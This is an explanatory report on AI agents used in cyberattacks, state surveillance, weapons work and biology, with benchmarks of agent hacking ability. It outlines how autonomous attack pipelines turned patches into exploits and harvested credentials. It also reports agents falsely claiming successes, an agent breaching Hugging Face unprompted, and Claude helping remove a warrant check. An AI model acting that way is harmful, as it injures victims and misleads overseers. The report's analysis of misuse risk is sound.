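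The victims who replied to Reuters played down the damage. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had affected only a standalone site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site that one of its vendors runs. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims did not respond. Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, the hacker took.

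Victims have confirmed only a few of the 100 break-ins. Those confirmations show that some of the agents' records are accurate. The records are good evidence of what the agents tried but weaker evidence of what worked, since the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign sometimes reported successes they had not had.

### What each attempt cost

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per site tried | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | About $4 |
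| Share of sites breached | 100 ÷ 1,200 | About 8%, or one in 12 |
| Cost per break-in | $5,000 ÷ 100 | About $50 |

These figures are approximate because the $5,000 is Fagerland's estimate and both counts are minimums. If half of the reported break-ins were false, each real one would still have cost only about $100.

At 23 hours each, 100 break-ins come to 2,300 hours. That is more than a year of 40-hour weeks for one person, although an expert might work faster. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 500 hours, when Fagerland made his count, so the agents must have been working on four or five of the successful break-ins at a time, in addition to the failed attempts.

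The low price matters most for small targets. An attack makes financial sense if the chance of success multiplied by the value of a break-in is more than the cost of an attempt. At $4 an attempt and an 8% success rate, an attacker using agents breaks even on sites worth $50 each. An expert who spent five hours on each site, valued that time at $40 an hour and succeeded equally often would spend $200 per attempt, or $2,500 per break-in. A shop whose customer list would sell for $500 would not be worth the expert's time, but it would bring in ten times the cost of a break-in with agents.

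Bissa Scanner's operator had already tried millions of targets at low cost with conventional programs. But a scanner tests every site for the same known flaws, so it poses little threat to a shop that has installed its updates. Agents can study each site separately and change their approach when something fails. This used to take a skilled person's time, so the owner of a small site could reasonably assume that nobody would spend a day attacking it.

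Large companies have small sites too, such as SharkNinja's support pages, so a famous company's presence on the list of victims is poor evidence that the agents can get through its main defences.

The price may also be lower than usual, because this hacker was the most prolific of those Fagerland observed and the others may have paid more for each success. One of the others stole a large amount of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

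### What the $50 leaves out

The $50 covers only the use of AI models. The hacker also had to set up Cairn, assemble the targets and read the results. If this work took 100 hours, valued at $40 an hour, the cost per break-in would rise to $90. But the hacker may not have paid for the AI, since other attackers have used stolen API keys.

A break-in also brings in no money by itself, as the OALABS case showed. If only one breached site in ten earns the hacker anything, each profitable break-in costs $500 in model use. Online shops may be easier to profit from than most targets, because criminals can sell card numbers in bulk without negotiating with the victim. In September 2026, Gambit Security described another campaign involving agents, in which attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company.

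The risk of arrest is harder to put a price on, and it grows with the number of victims. If each break-in has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to the hacker's arrest, the chance of arrest over 100 break-ins is about 9.5%. For someone who would give up $100,000 to avoid prison, that risk is equivalent to about $9,500, nearly twice the cost of the AI. For a hacker in a country that does not extradite its citizens, the risk may be close to zero. Agents do little to change this risk, except that they let one person accumulate victims much faster.

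### The JadePuffer ransomware

Fagerland said the campaign proved that agents anyone can buy can complete complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Others had already made similar claims about different attacks. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic had found what it called the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. In that campaign, GTG-1002, people still approved the break-ins and decided what data to keep.

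On 1 July 2026, Sysdig described the JadePuffer ransomware attack, the next to be called a first. The attack started with a known flaw in software for building AI applications. An agent then explored the victim's systems, collected credentials, moved to other machines and encrypted data, retrying steps that failed.

Sources differ on how autonomous JADEPUFFER was. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes it as potentially the first ransomware attack in which a language model automated every stage. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the agent acted autonomously "after initial deployment", which leaves a person to decide whether to start. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group's more modest view that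 the agent can carry out "large parts" of an attack.

In the most sceptical account, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel points out that a person still directed the model. He also thinks this person was unskilled, because the attack kept no decryption keys and gave no working payment address. The article quotes no new evidence against Sysdig's technical findings.

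These mistakes show a drawback of leaving an agent unsupervised. The agent could tell when a login failed and try again, but encrypting files without keeping the key produces no error message. An experienced extortionist who checked the ransom note would probably have noticed that nobody could pay. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, judged that the programs agents wrote were still unreliable and likely to result in unusable ransom demands. It also had not seen anyone selling ready-made kits for attacks by agents. By autumn, criminals had less need to buy one because they were using free platforms such as Cairn.

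Six days after Sysdig's announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still described fully autonomous attacks as a future threat, warning that attackers would "soon" be able to carry them out across a whole intrusion, according to Assured (2026).

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In a much faster operation in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money used agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the attack that September. The report comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking hackers, which works with Mandiant, the company's unit for investigating break-ins.

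The attacker built a scaffold from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents scanned for targets, harvested credentials and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The agents worked from inside an organisation's cloud systems, so their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate source.

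Accounts differ on whether the attacker or the agents broke into those cloud systems. In SiliconANGLE's account, the attacker got in first and then assembled the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the break-in among the agents' actions. Getting in is often the hardest step, and if the attacker did it, the agents automated only the work that followed.

CyberInsider writes that the attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours. GTG-1002's scaffold had taken intensive human work to build. The new attacker had playbooks ready, and the six hours may not include the time spent writing them. Even so, the comparison suggests that the work needed to prepare an attack fell considerably in less than a year.

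Collecting credentials is only an early stage of most crimes. Using thousands of logins, or selling them, would take the attacker more time.

Google did not describe this case as fully autonomous. It said in the same report that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

### Google's exploit_agent

Google's position changed within ten weeks. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described "highly-automated intrusions". On 16 November, a new edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system called exploit_agent that needed no human to find and exploit flaws.

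Investigators found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes how it worked. The system monitored widely used web software for security patches. When a patch came out, several agents compared the code before and after the patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. The system did not need zero-days because it exploited websites that had not yet installed the patch.

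The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and keeping hidden access to hacked websites. One script removed hidden access left by rival attackers. The stolen data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state.

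Otto's article describes an attack without a human "at any stage of the intrusion", but it quotes Google as saying only that attackers managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That covers breaking in but not necessarily what happens afterwards. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, also says only that the operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. The scripts for later stages could have run automatically, or a person could have started them.

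Markovic also quotes a comment in a settings file mentioning an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the system as a trial. Neither article gives the number of break-ins or the cost, so the system's results can't be compared with those of the hacker who used Cairn. Writing an exploit that works is also much harder than drafting one. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. An agent that runs its own exploits can at least find out which ones fail.

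Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but exploit_agent is not evidence of this, because it starts from flaws that the software's maker has already fixed.

Google had a commercial interest in the announcement. On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a Google product that uses AI to defend against such attacks. This is a reason to be cautious about the broader claims, but the stolen data on the server is good evidence that the operation had real victims.

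### Which decisions people kept

| Case | What agents did without a person | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer (July 2026) | Explored the network, took credentials, encrypted data and demanded a ransom | Deployed the agent and, according to Expel, directed it |
| Credential theft (reported September 2026) | Scanned, harvested credentials and fixed technical problems | Set the goal, supplied the playbooks and perhaps broke into the cloud systems |
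| Cairn campaign (October 2026) | Studied each site, found a way in and used it | Chose the kind of target and the preferred tactics |
| exploit_agent (November 2026) | Worked out flaws from repairs, wrote exploits and ran them | Built the system, connected it to AI models and probably chose French sites |

Each "first" refers to something different. Sysdig's was the first ransomware operation run by an agent, and Google's was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. Fagerland's hacker had started in September, well before Google's announcement, with agents that also worked out for themselves how to break into websites. A claim to have found the first case often means only that the company had not seen one before. Google's September report covered April to June, so it would not have included an attack that Sysdig disclosed in July.

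"Fully automated" has a similar problem, because it can describe a single stage or a whole crime. In all four cases, a person decided to commit the crime and prepared the agents for it. But people no longer approved individual steps, which GTG-1002's operators had still done. The hacker with the short instructions, like the train traveller who allows any purchase under £90, decided in advance without knowing exactly what the agent would do.

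The phrase "no human in the loop" better fits an incident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the agent stole data over several days with no human hacker behind it. Nobody gained from the attack, so it is evidence of what an agent can do by accident rather than what it adds to a criminal's abilities.

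The decisions still left to a person may make little difference to victims, since a shop that loses its customers' card numbers is harmed just as much whether a person or an agent chose the targets. Those decisions matter more for estimating how many sites one attacker can breach. Someone who has to approve every break-in can handle only so many a day, but someone who gives one instruction in advance is limited mainly by money and by the time it takes to use what the agents steal.

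### Speed at the expense of stealth

Google's analysts write that the new attack systems "trade stealth for velocity". The agents make many attempts, and their traffic and the code they leave behind can help defenders recognise them.

Trading stealth for speed makes sense for a criminal who doesn't care which sites are breached. If a shop notices the agents and blocks them, the attacker has lost about $4 and still has more than a thousand other sites to try. Suppose a quieter method took ten times as long per site and succeeded half the time. In the three weeks that the hacker spent on 1,200 sites, the quieter method would cover 120 and breach 60, while the noisy method breached more than 100.

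A spy after one company's secrets can't move on to another target as easily as a card thief can. An alarm may end the operation, and a spy usually needs to stay hidden for months, while a card thief may need only a few hours. Spies are nevertheless trying these systems. Otto reports that Google saw free attack software used against an American aerospace organisation, and that a group linked to China was building its own system, probably for espionage. Google expects such attacks to become stealthier as the models and the software around them improve.

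For now, the noise gives defenders a chance to stop a break-in before it succeeds, if someone is watching. The agents typically needed 23 hours for each site, which would give a company with round-the-clock security staff enough time to respond, but a small shop may have nobody who reads its logs. The credential theft left even well-staffed companies less time, and John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

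## Harmful projects other than hacking: surveillance, weapons and biology

The French-speaking activist who used stolen API keys, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, also built a search engine for the data taken from political organisations in spring 2026. Anyone could use it to search by name for people linked to a political movement. Exposing people's private details like this is usually called doxxing.

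### A search engine for stolen personal data

According to Anthropic, the activist targeted 42 organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identifies several of the targets as French far-right organisations. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, describes what appears to be the same case, involving members of a far-right party, people at a training institute, users of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*.

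The activist's success rate of one in three was much higher than the 8% of the hacker who used Cairn. The activist concentrated on far fewer targets and had an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. Claude helped write and test this exploit, which worked on at least four sites.

The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some of them from minors. The search engine combined this material with data from other breaches, such as national health numbers and justice system records. It held tens of millions of rows, but one person can appear in many of them.

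Combining the data made it more dangerous. For example, if a party's membership list contains only names and email addresses, and an old leak from an online shop contains email addresses and home addresses, matching the email addresses can reveal where a party member lives. Doing this for millions of rows takes software that recognises the same person in different files, ranks the matches and keeps working as new files arrive. A company building a customer database would normally give that job to several engineers, but Anthropic writes that one person created the entire platform.

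That may overstate what one person did. Paquette leaves open whether the culprit was one hacker or a team, and reports that at least one other AI, a Chinese one, helped collect and sort the data.

The activist wanted to publish the data, so they didn't need to find a buyer or a victim willing to pay. The attacker in the OALABS case, who wanted money, also breached at least 14 organisations but apparently earned nothing from them. An activist with the same data could do all the intended harm by putting it online.

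According to *Données de Marine Le Pen exposées* (Baba Aissa, 2026), search engines of this kind resurface regularly in France, and people who try them run many risks themselves. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report had also combined data from several French breaches into a searchable service, alongside a shop for stolen payment cards. The agents therefore made a familiar kind of harm easier to commit. In this case, the harm fell on people because of their political opinions, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data.

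### A phone surveillance platform for Mali

Another one-person project had government backing. Anthropic believes that GTG-50027 is an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali, who works with the state intelligence service. The consultant used Claude to write Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring phones on all three national mobile networks. Together, the networks have roughly 25 million SIM cards, about equal to Mali's population.

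The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who switches SIM cards, identify people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match a phone's user against the national biometric register. A language model then writes a dossier on any phone number an official enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the software that writes the dossiers. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society.

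A project like this would normally need specialists in phone networks, databases and speech recognition. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's "primary engineering workforce" and the consultant as its only human user.

But the consultant could not have obtained the phone data through engineering alone. Phone companies carry the calls and the state keeps the biometric register, so someone with authority over both must have let the platform connect to them. Anthropic does not explain how this happened, but the access almost certainly came from the state. A private person with the same software would have had an empty database. The French-speaking activist had no such backing and had to break into organisations one at a time, getting mailboxes and membership lists rather than a whole country's phone calls.

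The 25 million figure is the number of SIM cards the platform can cover. The number of people officials have requested dossiers on is unknown, and Anthropic cannot easily find out, because the finished platform runs on local models at the customer's site. For the same reason, banning the consultant's account did not shut down the platform.

Mali might have got such a system without AI. Governments with few programmers can buy surveillance software, and Anthropic describes one apparent supplier, S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean company whose platform sorts social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. The agent probably made the system cheaper and spared the agency from depending on a foreign company. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) similarly quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that AI makes state surveillance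 cheaper and more efficient but does not change whom governments target.

Cheaper surveillance can still reach more people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how it is becoming easier for governments to spy on dissidents, journalists and human rights activists. One barrier was the need to employ engineers, any of whom might refuse to remove a warrant check or tell a reporter about the request. A consultant working with an agent doesn't have to persuade any colleagues. The model can also refuse, but the request often looks like an ordinary programming task. Claude turned down explicit requests from two Iranian surveillance units to profile people, but it helped them with much of their software.

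Agents also save labour in analysing what a surveillance system collects. Anthropic describes a religious affairs intelligence unit in China that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. One of the Iranian units used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A person who spent ten seconds on each tweet would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks.

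### The rocket test in Yemen

The search engine and the phone platform needed only working software and data, but a weapon also has to work as a physical object. Anthropic's report describes a cell in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, which steers and steadies a vehicle in flight.

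The cell ran several copies of the agent at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to Claude for help working out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and the 2,000-kilometre range was only a goal.

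Agents can improve guidance software quickly in a simulation, where each flight costs almost nothing and the program can measure how far the rocket missed. But a simulation contains only the problems that its makers thought to include. Each real flight uses up a rocket, so an agent gets very few attempts, compared with the thousand times it could retry a login in an afternoon. After a failed flight, the wreckage may not show whether the fault lay in the code, the motor or the assembly.

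One failed launch is weak evidence that the software was bad, since well-funded rocket programmes also fail early tests. The launch is better evidence that the cell had already made a lot of progress without AI. Anthropic found that the people in all four of its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The agents did the work of programmers whom the cell lacked or preferred not to hire. The cell could also continue to some extent without the agents, because it had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline.

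The other weapons projects differed in how close they came to a usable weapon. A small team of Russian freelancers, who as far as Anthropic can tell were not working as part of the state, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without a person's approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. A China-based researcher used Claude to build about 16 modules for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher's software may be complete, but it is useful only to someone with military aircraft, just as the platform in Mali is useful only to someone with access to the phone networks.

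### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology also involves work that a person has to do by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that tested whether AI models helped people with little laboratory experience carry out a series of difficult tasks. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus.

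The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one group, of 77 people, could also use AI. They had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the tasks, and they had to work out which materials to request. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

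The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Almost nobody did, and AI made no significant difference:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, the easiest core task, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

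On the main measure, only one fewer participant succeeded with AI than without it. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not show that AI gave no help.

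Other results point to a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than a test planned in advance.

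Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful work looks like. The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily spot. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones for one of the core tasks. A programmer's agent would have received an error message, whereas a wrong choice in a laboratory may not show until an experiment fails days later for no obvious reason.

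The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain restricted materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The success rates in both groups are therefore probably higher than a novice could achieve alone. The effect on the comparison between the groups is less clear, because AI might have been more useful for planning and purchasing than for laboratory work.

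The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and used them mostly as chatbots that answered questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or as an estimate of what models could do with additional tools or laboratory automation. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. The trial remains good evidence that scores on written biology tests overstate what a novice can do by hand, but it doesn't measure how large that gap is now.

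### Scientists whose intentions are unclear

Anthropic also published five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The company does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. According to The Next Web, Klein told The New York Times that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

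These scientists were already trained, unlike the novices in the trial, and at least some had access to laboratories, so the models mainly saved them time on desk work. One used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Another exchanged thousands of messages with older models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

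Such cases are not typical of the research that Anthropic sees. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. But they show that a provider can learn little about a person's aims from technical questions, because the questions would look much the same whether the person was developing a treatment or a weapon.

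### Why a wider pool of capable people could be dangerous

Very few people want to kill at random on a large scale, and most of those who do lack the means. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if the means became easy to obtain. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed glass and metal from everyday life, so someone would eventually have destroyed a city.

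Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people are almost certain to devastate civilisation with it. These people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. His broader hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, such devastation will at some point become extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes before they happen and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

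A simple calculation shows why the number of capable people matters. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to, and that this willingness has nothing to do with ability. If *n* people are able, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| People able to do it | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
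| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% |

The danger in this example grows only because more people have the ability to do harm, not because anyone becomes more malicious. This is the reason to worry about agents that replace skilled labour. The effect may be larger than calculated, because scientists and engineers train for years among colleagues and supervisors, who may notice if someone has violent intentions. If an agent makes that training unnecessary, those colleagues and supervisors lose the chance to notice.

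Bostrom points out that the more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave civilisation vulnerable. An agent that lets thousands of people break into online shops can cause many losses, but society can absorb each one. If a single successful attack could kill millions, a small increase in the number of people able to carry it out would matter much more.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

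### What still stands in the way

The first reply is that people willing to cause mass death may be much rarer than one in a million, or less determined than the argument assumes. In the cases here, the activist wanted to expose political opponents, the consultant had a government customer and the cell in Yemen was building military weapons. None is known to have wanted indiscriminate mass death. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic chose a few notable cases and people with such aims have good reason to hide them. Bostrom's imagined bombers also include extortionists and people who simply want to see what would happen, and such people outnumber those who want civilisation to end.

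In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's idea before its formal publication. He doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups, and warned of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance to prevent this.

Willingness and knowledge are also not enough for an attack to succeed. In the table's third row, an average of one person in a million capable people is willing. If that person's attempt has a one in 100 chance of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. The need for scarce materials and practical skill, along with the risk of detection, keeps that chance low, and an agent affects each of these differently.

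Materials are the strongest barrier where they are scarce. Bostrom argues that the world was lucky that each nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. An agent can explain the physics to anyone but can't supply these materials. This protection is weaker in biology, because living things reproduce and a laboratory needs far less industrial support than an enrichment plant.

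In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 19 out of 20 novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. This gives some idea of how much practical skill matters. The need for such skill will probably become less of a barrier as models get better at spotting mistakes and machines do more of the laboratory work. It is least of a barrier to people who are already trained, such as the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases.

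Physical projects also give investigators more opportunities to detect them. A person who builds a weapon has to buy, store and test materials, often over months, and each step may attract a supplier's or a neighbour's attention. The activist's search engine needed only computers and files. By the time anyone noticed it, strangers could already have copied the private details, and an arrest would not remove those copies.

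Experts nevertheless consider the danger serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. On average, the experts judged the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years to be above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. This figure is a summary of opinion rather than an observed frequency. The study also set a far lower threshold for a catastrophe than Bostrom did, including events that caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A single very costly cyberattack could count, as could a state's use of a weapon. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence for general concern about misuse than for the specific fear of a lone killer.

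Bostrom argues that if a discovery suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, civilisation could reliably protect itself only with constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Agents make such surveillance cheaper to build. In Mali, one consultant built the intelligence service a system that can cover nearly every phone in the country, and the government there has a record of detaining its critics. A state with that power might catch someone planning a massacre, but it can also use the same dossiers against journalists, and repression may drive some people towards the violence that the surveillance was supposed to prevent.

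## What controlled tests and account records measure

Controlled tests fill some of the gaps in attackers' logs, because researchers choose the target, repeat the attempt and record failures as well as successes.

### Ten professionals and an agent on the same network

Companies pay specialists called penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten security professionals to test a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI agents the same task. Each professional received $2,000 and could work for up to ten hours over four days.

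The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model sends subagents to investigate different machines, and another component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, while the other mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Findings earned points for their technical difficulty and the damage an attacker could do with them.

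| Participant | Rank | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 of 3 |
| CyAgent (an earlier research scaffold), GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have ranked second or third on valid findings, severity or difficulty alone, so its high rank doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the three measures. But they ran each version only once, and ten people are too few for a reliable statistical test.

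ARTEMIS was wrong more often than the professionals. Seven of the 22 findings from its two versions were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, it took a normal response from the server as evidence that default passwords had worked, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. Claude had made the same kind of false claim to GTG-1002.

ARTEMIS's other weakness was graphical software. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS found the flaw only when the researchers gave it hints. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load the server's web page. ARTEMIS didn't need the page because it worked from the command line.

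The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for one version of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. That version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours that counted, the $18 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the $59 version about $66, compared with $87 for an average professional paid $60 an hour. The agents' figures cover only the use of the models, not the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network.

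GPT-5's rank depended heavily on the scaffold. It came seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent after less than two hours. A poor result may therefore reflect only a poor scaffold, and an attacker with a better one could do more with the same model.

The study can't show which participants a real security team would have caught, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Every participant also received a student account, so nobody had to steal a first login. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

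### Simulated company networks

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far an agent gets through a cyberattack without human help. It builds imitation company networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

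In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps and completed three of ten runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got about as far on average and completed two runs. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs.

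The Last Ones contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

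| Model | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate of 74% or more, so this result is much more certain than the April results. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

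Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than intended, so they began much like an intruder who already has a foothold. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. The test is therefore strong evidence that an agent can work its way through a well-built network alone, but weak evidence that it can get in from outside or go unnoticed.

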